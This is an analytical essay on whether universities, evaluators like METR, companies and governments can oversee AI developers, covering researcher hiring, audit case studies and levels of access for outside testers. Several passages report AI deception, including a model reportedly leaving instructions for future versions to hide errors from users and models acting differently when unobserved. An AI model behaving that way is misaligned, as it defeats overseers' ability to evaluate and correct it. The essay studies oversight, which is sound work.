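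METR now has far more money than it had two years ago. In six months of 2026, it raised commitments worth more than five times its contributions for all of 2024, though this somewhat exaggerates the growth because donors may pay a commitment over several years. RAND (2024), the American research institute, announced in October 2024 that a group of philanthropists had committed about $38 million to RAND and METR for a joint project. For-profit evaluators are growing as well. CNBC reported that Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

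Few university laboratories could match these budgets. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test would require buying information about secret software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and some of the other bidders are governments.

However, money hasn't solved METR's staffing problem. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Universities train many of the people who could fill those jobs. That training would be useful even if no professor ever tested a company's model, but this is an argument for teaching more than for oversight by academics.

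The clearest advantage of universities is their breadth of expertise. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, and SecureBio studies biology. A large university has doctors, lawyers, economists and psychologists who can each recognise a chatbot's mistakes in their own subject, often using the same version as everyone else. An alignment researcher can work with them on problems that a specialist evaluator has no reason to take up.

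Government institutes have an advantage over universities and nonprofits because governments have the power to stop a company. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI, starting in August 2026. But governments can be slow to work out how to use such powers. The White House acted on GPT-5.6 before it had finished building a system for testing models.

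Government bodies also change with politics. Chris Fall resigned as head of the American institute after three months, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Trump administration reportedly planned to dismiss all of that agency's probationary employees, according to Lawfare's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*. METR was founded only in 2022 and depends on continued donations.

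Universities last a long time, and tenure can keep a critic in place for decades, but their AI researchers may not stay. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites an estimate that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A university that loses its best young evaluators may not be much of a check on AI companies.

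Universities can't replace METR or a regulator, but they have a role in oversight that no other body fully fills. That is a good reason to keep some academics evaluating products that the public can use, especially in specialised subjects. It gives little reason to prefer academics for inspecting unreleased models, or to think that oversight is the main thing universities offer.

### When a researcher is easy to replace

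Suppose an alignment researcher is choosing between a company and a university. The numbers are invented. At the company she would produce 10 units of useful research a year. If she turned the job down, the company would hire the next-best applicant, who would produce 8. At the university she would produce 6.

Comparing her 10 units at the company with her 6 at the university overstates the case for the company, which would get 8 units without her. She adds only 2 by joining. If the university post would otherwise stay empty, she adds all 6 by taking it. In that case, she adds 4 more units of research at the university than at the company, before counting the value of her oversight.

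This is awkward for the claim that oversight is the main reason to keep her there. The easier she is to replace in the company, the stronger the case for the university, but the case then rests on her research. Oversight matters more under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Research she adds in the company | Research she adds in the university | Oversight needed to favour the university |
|---|---|---|---|
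| Only the company has a replacement, who would produce 8 | 2 | 6 | None |
| The university also has a replacement, who would produce 5 | 2 | 1 | More than 1 unit |
| Only the company has a replacement, but its other staff would do 5 of her 6 university units anyway | 2 | 1 | More than 1 unit |
| Neither has a replacement | 10 | 6 | More than 4 units |

Oversight determines whether a researcher is worth keeping at a university when the university could easily replace her, when companies would duplicate her research, or when the company that wants to hire her would struggle to fill the job. Duplication is probably more common in alignment than in the areas that Strauss and colleagues found companies neglecting. A professor who studies medical misinformation may therefore be worth keeping for the research alone, while one who improves standard alignment methods may also need to do some useful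 auditing.

The next-best applicant's other options matter too. If the company turned him down and he produced 4 units at a nonprofit, her joining would add 2 units at the company and 4 at the nonprofit, for a total of 6. She would add the same amount at the university (first row of the table).

An academic's oversight work is replaceable too. If METR or another professor would have found the same flaw a week later, her audit adds only a week's warning. But a company that can replace one researcher may not be able to replace a hundred. If many people stayed in universities, companies would have to hire weaker applicants, and each additional person who stayed would reduce company research by more than the last.

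All of this is hard to quantify. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* reports that far more people want to join companies' safety teams than the companies can hire, but its author didn't know how much worse the next applicant would be. METR's trouble hiring suggests that good evaluators may be harder to replace than company researchers. This supports the case for oversight, though METR could equally use the same argument to recruit someone away from a university.

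### Staying out and joining

Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argue that society may lose the expertise to govern AI as companies draw professors and students away from universities. They call the concentration of AI knowledge inside companies the "Silicon Tower". Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, have both seen colleagues leave. Neither is an alignment researcher. Their concern is broader than testing models, since legislators and courts also need advisers who understand AI and don't work for the companies that make it.

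Celia Ford, writing in Hashim's newsletter, listed other academics who went to Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2026, including the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin. She worried that companies were hiring the outside experts best able to criticise them. Higher pay is part of the attraction, but Ford thought access might tempt them even more. She also warned against romanticising universities, where academics face bad incentives too, and noted that company staff were surprisingly open in criticising their employers.

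The best argument for joining an AI company is that outsiders may study problems the companies have already solved, or miss ones that appear only in newer models. Chandar and Frazier themselves report that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has, and that the median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. Some safety work, such as testing safeguards on an unreleased model, is very hard to do outside the company.

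Joining a company also makes it quicker to turn a research result into a safer product. An outsider has to hope that the right people at the company read a paper, believe it and change what they are doing, while *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that an insider has a manager whose job includes persuading them. This matters most to people who expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, because academic ideas might then arrive too late.

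Influence over a research team is different from influence over the company. The same post notes that many safety-focused employees, some of them very senior, left OpenAI in spring 2024 because they had lost confidence in its leaders. It also warns that new employees tend to drift towards their colleagues' views, perhaps without noticing. Employees do have some power when they act together. In 2023, staff support helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board removed him.

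Outside oversight also depends partly on people who join the companies. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let it see internal records and Korbak was there to answer technical questions. If everyone who cared about outside scrutiny stayed in a university, evaluators would have fewer people inside the companies willing to help them.

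## What outside academic evaluations have found and whether companies responded

The fourth premise is that companies change their conduct because of what academics find. For this to be true, academics have to find real faults, and companies have to act on those findings rather than make changes they had already planned. Some of the best evidence predates the wide use of chatbots. In 2018, two researchers published a test of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

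### Errors in face analysis software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product labelled a photographed face as male or female. The researchers had only black-box access, like any other customer.

About 80% of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through all three products. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

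| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product misclassified one in five darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men, a gap that a buyer who saw only the overall figures could have missed. Poor photographs could have explained some of the gap, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits. So Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were consistent and had the most varied skin types. The pattern was the same, and every mistake Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman.

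"Gender Shades" lists Buolamwini at MIT and Gebru at Microsoft Research, so one of the two authors worked for a company they were testing, and that company did best. This is a conflict of interest, but probably not a serious reason to doubt the result, because the paper explained how to rebuild the test and Microsoft's result for darker-skinned women was still embarrassing.

### Companies the study named and companies it didn't

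In December 2017 the researchers sent IBM, Microsoft and Megvii a version of the paper that did not name the companies. The New York Times named them in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos, neither of which the first study had named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows:

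| | Named in the first study? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

This comes close to a controlled comparison because all five companies' systems were tested on the same photographs on the same day. The three companies named in the first study did better than the other two. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence of a connection than the timing alone.

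In a real experiment, the researchers would have tested all five companies in 2017 and then named some of them at random. Nobody ran the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much they had improved by 2018. Amazon might have cut its error rate by as much as IBM did, from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also picked the two companies deliberately, Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. If the first study had already led Kairos to work on the problem, the comparison understates that study's effect.

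The named companies may also have learned to do well on this particular test. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the first paper contained enough detail for a company to collect the same portraits. In 2019, the American standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The improvements of 2018 may have been real, but similar faults remained across the industry.

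IBM's response is a good reason for outsiders to repeat a test after a company announces a fix. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Amazon disputed the follow-up study, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product and had tested face analysis rather than the face recognition that police use.

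In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. By then, campaigners and politicians had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years, and several American cities had restricted the technology. But the announcements came during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

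The first study probably made the three companies fix their products sooner. The size of the effect is unknown, and it may not have come from public naming alone. IBM released its new version about two weeks after the New York Times article, so it had probably started work when the researchers contacted it privately. IBM knew by then that the study would be published, which may have been enough to prompt the work.

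### Asking companies to disclose more

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to ask companies to reveal how they build their most valuable products. This is a much bigger request than asking a company to correct a lopsided error rate, which it can often do by training on more varied photographs. The index scores developers of general-purpose AI models on 100 yes-or-no questions, giving them a point for disclosing, for example, how much computing power they used in training or which outsiders tested the model for risks. The index measures openness, so a company with a high score may still have an unsafe model.

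| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is good evidence that academics can get companies to disclose information. In the first edition, the researchers scored whatever was already public. In the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. The change in method therefore explains much of the higher score, but companies published the new information because the researchers had asked for it.

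*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that most of this progress had disappeared. The averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers made many questions stricter and kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years also fell, with Meta losing 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14.

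Some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that Microsoft provided its computing power but didn't disclose this in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. These cases are clearer evidence of a retreat than the average score because stricter questions can't explain them.

Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's summary of its own index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. The researchers wrote the reports for six companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high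 on average, partly because they could include facts that outsiders could not find.

Companies gave some substantial reasons for withholding information. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. Anthropic said the information requested in 27 of the questions was proprietary. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason not to disclose their training data. IBM, however, scored 95 and even disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million to build. IBM probably had less to lose, because its model was far smaller than those of the frontier companies.

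IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, by 16. IBM was clearly working to satisfy the index, because its answers almost always followed the format of examples the researchers supplied. It also had a commercial reason to do well, since it advertises its models to businesses as trustworthy. The five largest American developers in the index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. Not every company wants to avoid last place, however, as xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for it with scores of 14.

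Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's authors, started work at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. The paper discloses this and reports that the scores were final before he started, that he took no further part, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### From a public request to a legal duty

Academic findings can also affect companies indirectly, through lawmakers. Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index contributed to the disclosure rules of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. They expected this requirement to raise future scores.

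*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) described peer-reviewed research that checked whether developers were complying with the mandate. The research came closer to an audit than the transparency index did, because the researchers could measure companies against a legal requirement and an official template. They found only five training data summaries to assess. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and a Swiss public project called Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

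OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary. Small teams with far less money had managed it, so it is hard to argue that the task was too difficult. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the law, but newer models had no grace period. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long promoted open-source software, supported the research and may have liked the finding that open-source developers did best, but anyone can check whether OpenAI has published a summary.

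The companies had been under this duty for seven months without risking a fine, because the EU could not impose penalties until August 2026. If they publish summaries now, the threat of a fine will be a more obvious explanation than the study. The study could still help regulators by showing them where to look.

### A leaderboard and a rival company

Some academic evaluations are written partly by researchers at a competitor of the companies they criticise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers often used the resulting ranking in their advertising. The researchers came from Cohere, a Canadian company whose models appear in the ranking, and from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other institutions.

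"The Leaderboard Illusion" analysed about two million comparisons, covering 243 models, from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. It found that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Publishing only the best score can raise a developer's result even if all the versions are equally good, because luck affects each score. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to make models that appeal to the site's voters.

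LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said it had published its policy on private testing a year earlier, and that a developer wasn't treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more versions. It also disputed the figures for open models. A Google DeepMind researcher said the paper had overstated Google's private testing of one model family, and Sara Hooker, who led the research at Cohere, promised a correction.

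LMArena defended private testing rather than denying it, so the central finding stands. It is less certain how much private testing distorted the ranking. A model that keeps collecting votes after release should gradually lose an advantage that came from luck, but keep one that came from being tuned to voters' tastes.

LMArena rejected the proposal to publish the scores of unreleased versions but was open to changing how often it showed each model to voters. It had already promised to tighten its policies a few weeks before the paper, after Meta promoted a high ranking for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released, which later ranked 32nd. The paper therefore deserves only part of the credit for any reforms. The criticism did not deter investors, who put $100 million into LMArena the following month.

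Cohere had an obvious interest in showing that the ranking favoured larger rivals. It also had a practical reason to investigate, because it had submitted models to the site and knew how the process worked. Its academic partners made the study more credible, although readers can't tell how much Cohere influenced the choice of question. Cohere itself declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index. Sayash Kapoor and Shayne Longpre, two of the academics who worked on that index, also co-wrote the leaderboard paper.

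### A mistaken alarm about ChatGPT

Outside critics can also be wrong. In July 2023, when many users were complaining that ChatGPT had got worse, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of the models behind it. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers appeared to have fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing had dropped from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made its best model less capable.

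Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton, published a reply the next day. They pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that knew nothing about primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". In their view, GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual guess to the other. The programming result was also misleading, because the June version had started adding formatting marks that stopped its code from running directly, and the original researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

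Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that were not prime. On the balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model would score about 51% by always answering "not prime", as the Princeton reply suggested. But 84% is much too high for a model that always answered "prime", so the March version was doing more than guessing. The decline was therefore real but smaller than the original paper reported, and the reply somewhat understated it.

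OpenAI had already denied making GPT-4 less capable. Two days after the paper appeared, it announced that it would keep the older versions available to developers for at least nine months longer than planned. It attributed the extension to feedback from customers and other users, many of whom had been complaining before the paper came out. The extension was useful because a change in the model's behavior can badly affect developers whose software depends on one version. If the paper did contribute, then a partly mistaken finding helped to bring about the extension, so a company's response does not prove that its critics were right.

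Other academics found the main error within a day, but the claim had already spread widely. They could find it because the researchers had published their questions and the models' answers. A mistake about an unreleased model that only one evaluator had seen would be much harder to correct.

### Grades from an advocacy group

The *AI Safety Index*, the evaluation closest to alignment research, gives companies letter grades. Its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI and in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Seven outside experts set the grades. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, six came from universities or business schools, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Robert Trager of Oxford, and the seventh was Sneha Revanur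 of the advocacy group Encode.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in its July edition, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of extremely capable AI. No company got more than a D+ in that category, and six got an F. The grading panel relies mainly on companies' published policies and research, news reports and a survey, and does not test the models itself.

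The grades don't seem to have made companies more cautious. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the panel accused the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments. The previous edition, in December 2025, had also given every company a D or an F for existential safety, according to Fortune (2025). Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but a company can rise because others got worse, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

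Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four companies, including Mistral, did not respond to the survey. All three companies that failed overall were in this group. Their grades may partly reflect how little the panel knew about them, much as companies that didn't write their own reports scored lower on transparency.

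Axios also notes that the panel's members share significant concerns about advanced AI, so they may be independent of the companies without being neutral. This matters more here than it did for face analysis, where anyone could count the photographs a product labelled wrongly. The grade for a company's plan to control superhuman AI depends on how dangerous the grader expects such AI to be. A panel less worried about advanced AI might have given higher grades on the same evidence, and a company can more easily dismiss a grade that rests on a disputed forecast.

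### What naming companies can be shown to achieve

The academics in these cases usually found something real. Even the flawed ChatGPT paper detected that the model's behaviour had changed without OpenAI telling users how. The evidence that companies acted because of academics is less consistent, and is strongest for *Gender Shades*. The fault was easy to measure, the companies could fix it within months, and the fix made their products better for paying customers. *Gender Shades* also compared competitors by name, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals.

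Few of these conditions hold when outsiders ask a company to reveal trade secrets or delay a profitable model. The transparency index led companies to disclose more for a year, but then many of them stopped. A high score was more valuable to IBM, which was marketing itself to businesses as trustworthy, than to OpenAI, which already had hundreds of millions of users.

None of the cases shows that the critics had to be academics. Cohere, Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute contributed to the studies, and a newspaper first told a wide audience which companies were in *Gender Shades*. A nonprofit with the same photographs could probably have got the same response from the companies. Universities did provide much of the expertise and some of the people who corrected mistakes.

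Researchers could measure the effect of public naming much better. They could test ten chatbots for the same fault, tell all ten companies privately, publicly name five at random, and test all ten again six months later. A larger improvement among the named five would be evidence that publicity adds something to a private warning. The fault would have to be fairly harmless, because it would be wrong to hide a dangerous one from the public for an experiment.

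The evidence that outside evaluations change what companies do is weak for alignment. The clearest success concerned software that labelled faces, and companies weakened their commitments even while being graded by the index that deals most directly with losing control of AI. They might have weakened those commitments further without the index, but nobody can show that. Alignment faults are also harder to fix than errors in labelling faces. Microsoft could improve its results with more varied photographs, but no company yet has a reliable way to stop a capable model from deceiving its testers, however much bad publicity the company gets.

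## What university researchers can see, test and publish

*Gender Shades* required no more access to Microsoft's and IBM's products than an ordinary customer has. An outsider usually needs much more access to find out whether a model deceives its testers, and how much more depends on the specific claim being tested.

### Levels of access

Researchers can type questions into a public product such as the ChatGPT app and save the answers. This is enough to show that a chatbot has given a patient dangerous advice, but it is a poor way to measure how often that happens, because the company can change the model at any time and may add filters. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

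A programming interface lets a researcher's software send a model thousands of questions. The researcher can repeat a question, compare error rates between languages, or give the model tools and watch it work as an agent. This is enough to check claims about average behaviour, such as how often a model answers medical questions correctly. But it is still black-box access, and it can't show what the model would do in situations nobody thought to test. Some interfaces also reveal how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls limited information of this kind grey-box access.

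Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and some companies sell a restricted version of it. Researchers can use fine-tuning to check whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only been trained not to reveal it. They can also test claims that safeguards still work after a customer has adapted the model. But a dangerous ability that doesn't appear with a restricted service might still appear with a less restricted one.

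White-box access lets researchers examine the numbers a model learned in training and the calculations it makes as it answers. They can look for signs that the model recognises a test, or that its written reasoning is not what produced its answer. The methods are imperfect, so the results are evidence rather than proof. Academics have this access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three 2025 evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR carried out without any company's involvement. However, findings about DeepSeek's models may not apply to Claude or GPT.

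Even a researcher with full access to a model's internals can't see how the company trained it. For that they need the training data, code, internal test results and records of how the company uses the model, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Only these records can confirm that a company followed its own safety policy, or that it didn't reward a model for hiding mistakes. OpenAI has published one example of what such records can reveal. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A professor testing the finished product might have noticed some hidden errors, but not the instructions.

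### What black-box tests can establish

Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit with only black-box access can't be rigorous. A model can receive so many different inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures. A company that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

A test that finds no dangerous answers can't rule out rare ones. Suppose a professor asks a chatbot 3,000 randomly chosen medical questions and finds no dangerous answers. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of questions). If patients ask the chatbot 10 million such questions a month, it could be giving them about 10,000 dangerous answers. This limit also assumes that the chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Dan Selsam, a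 researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

A professor with an ordinary account can show that a chatbot is faulty, since a single dangerous answer disproves a claim that it never gives one. But this black-box access isn't enough to certify that the chatbot is safe, so it suits a critic better than an auditor.

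*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box tests, which provide direct evidence about the system people will use, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that a rigorous audit needs more. Both sides include people with something to gain. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which benefits if companies give evaluators more access. Google, which would have had to give that access, told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

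### Bans and legal threats

Even black-box tests require an account, which the company can close. AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users from trying to get harmful material out of a model, but safety testers often have to try. Longpre and colleagues found that the leading companies' terms ruled out independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

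A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who waited to see what happened to others before starting, chose milder subjects, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it shows how the rules can deter people but not how many they deter. At a 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of abandoned research would be very helpful to people campaigning for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

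People who look for security flaws in ordinary software have better legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors not to charge those who do this in good faith. Geiger argued that the law should also explicitly protect testing AI for problems such as bias and harmful answers.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test in good faith and follow published rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could pose as a researcher, the proposal would let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or else give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Universities would be well placed to choose who gets an account, since they know their researchers and can discipline them.

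In 2023, many prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour for such work. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarised its team's review of seven major developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection.

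Researchers who find a flaw may not know where to report it. In an April talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that these researchers usually kept quiet, emailed one company or posted on social media. He proposed a standard form with enough detail for companies to reproduce the problem, and a system for sending the report to every company affected, because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. Ordinary software security already has reporting channels and rewards, and Google alone had paid $12 million in the previous year to people who found software flaws. By the time of the talk, OpenAI and Anthropic had started offering rewards for some AI flaws too.

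### Access on the company's terms

A safe harbour would protect people who test released products, but they would still need an invitation to test an unreleased model. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes, and that people without contacts might never hear back. They thought a backlog of applications was part of the reason.

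The company also decides how long the evaluator gets. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. OpenAI then gave it only four days, though SecureBio's disclosure standard suggests 20. SecureBio could have refused, but OpenAI could then have released Astra without SecureBio's tests. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

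Evaluators had little time even to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the three investigators first got two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Companies often set conditions on publication. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. In return, METR could test a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's unedited reasoning. For a review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work with the company's internal code for three weeks. The public got a broad summary of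 the 61-page report OpenAI received. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

None of this shows that OpenAI has punished an evaluator for a harsh report. But even without punishment, an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to be tactful, as METR has acknowledged about itself.

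### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments would give the public a clearer view of how companies manage risks and would support its commitments under the White House accord.

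| | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
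| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

METR will see records of reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, and test copies of the model saved during training. A professor with a public account can't do either. This kind of access lets evaluators investigate whether training encouraged a model to misbehave, as well as whether the finished model does.

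OpenAI keeps a good deal of control over who assesses it and which employees they interview. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees who had just seen OpenAI dismiss three colleagues in a dispute partly about contact with evaluators may not want to approach the team under that rule.

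Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a check that Amodei listed first when he proposed embedded evaluators. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

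Transluce's terms include some useful protections. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, and it will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Altman had promised in September that Transluce would have access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce wrote that it does not.

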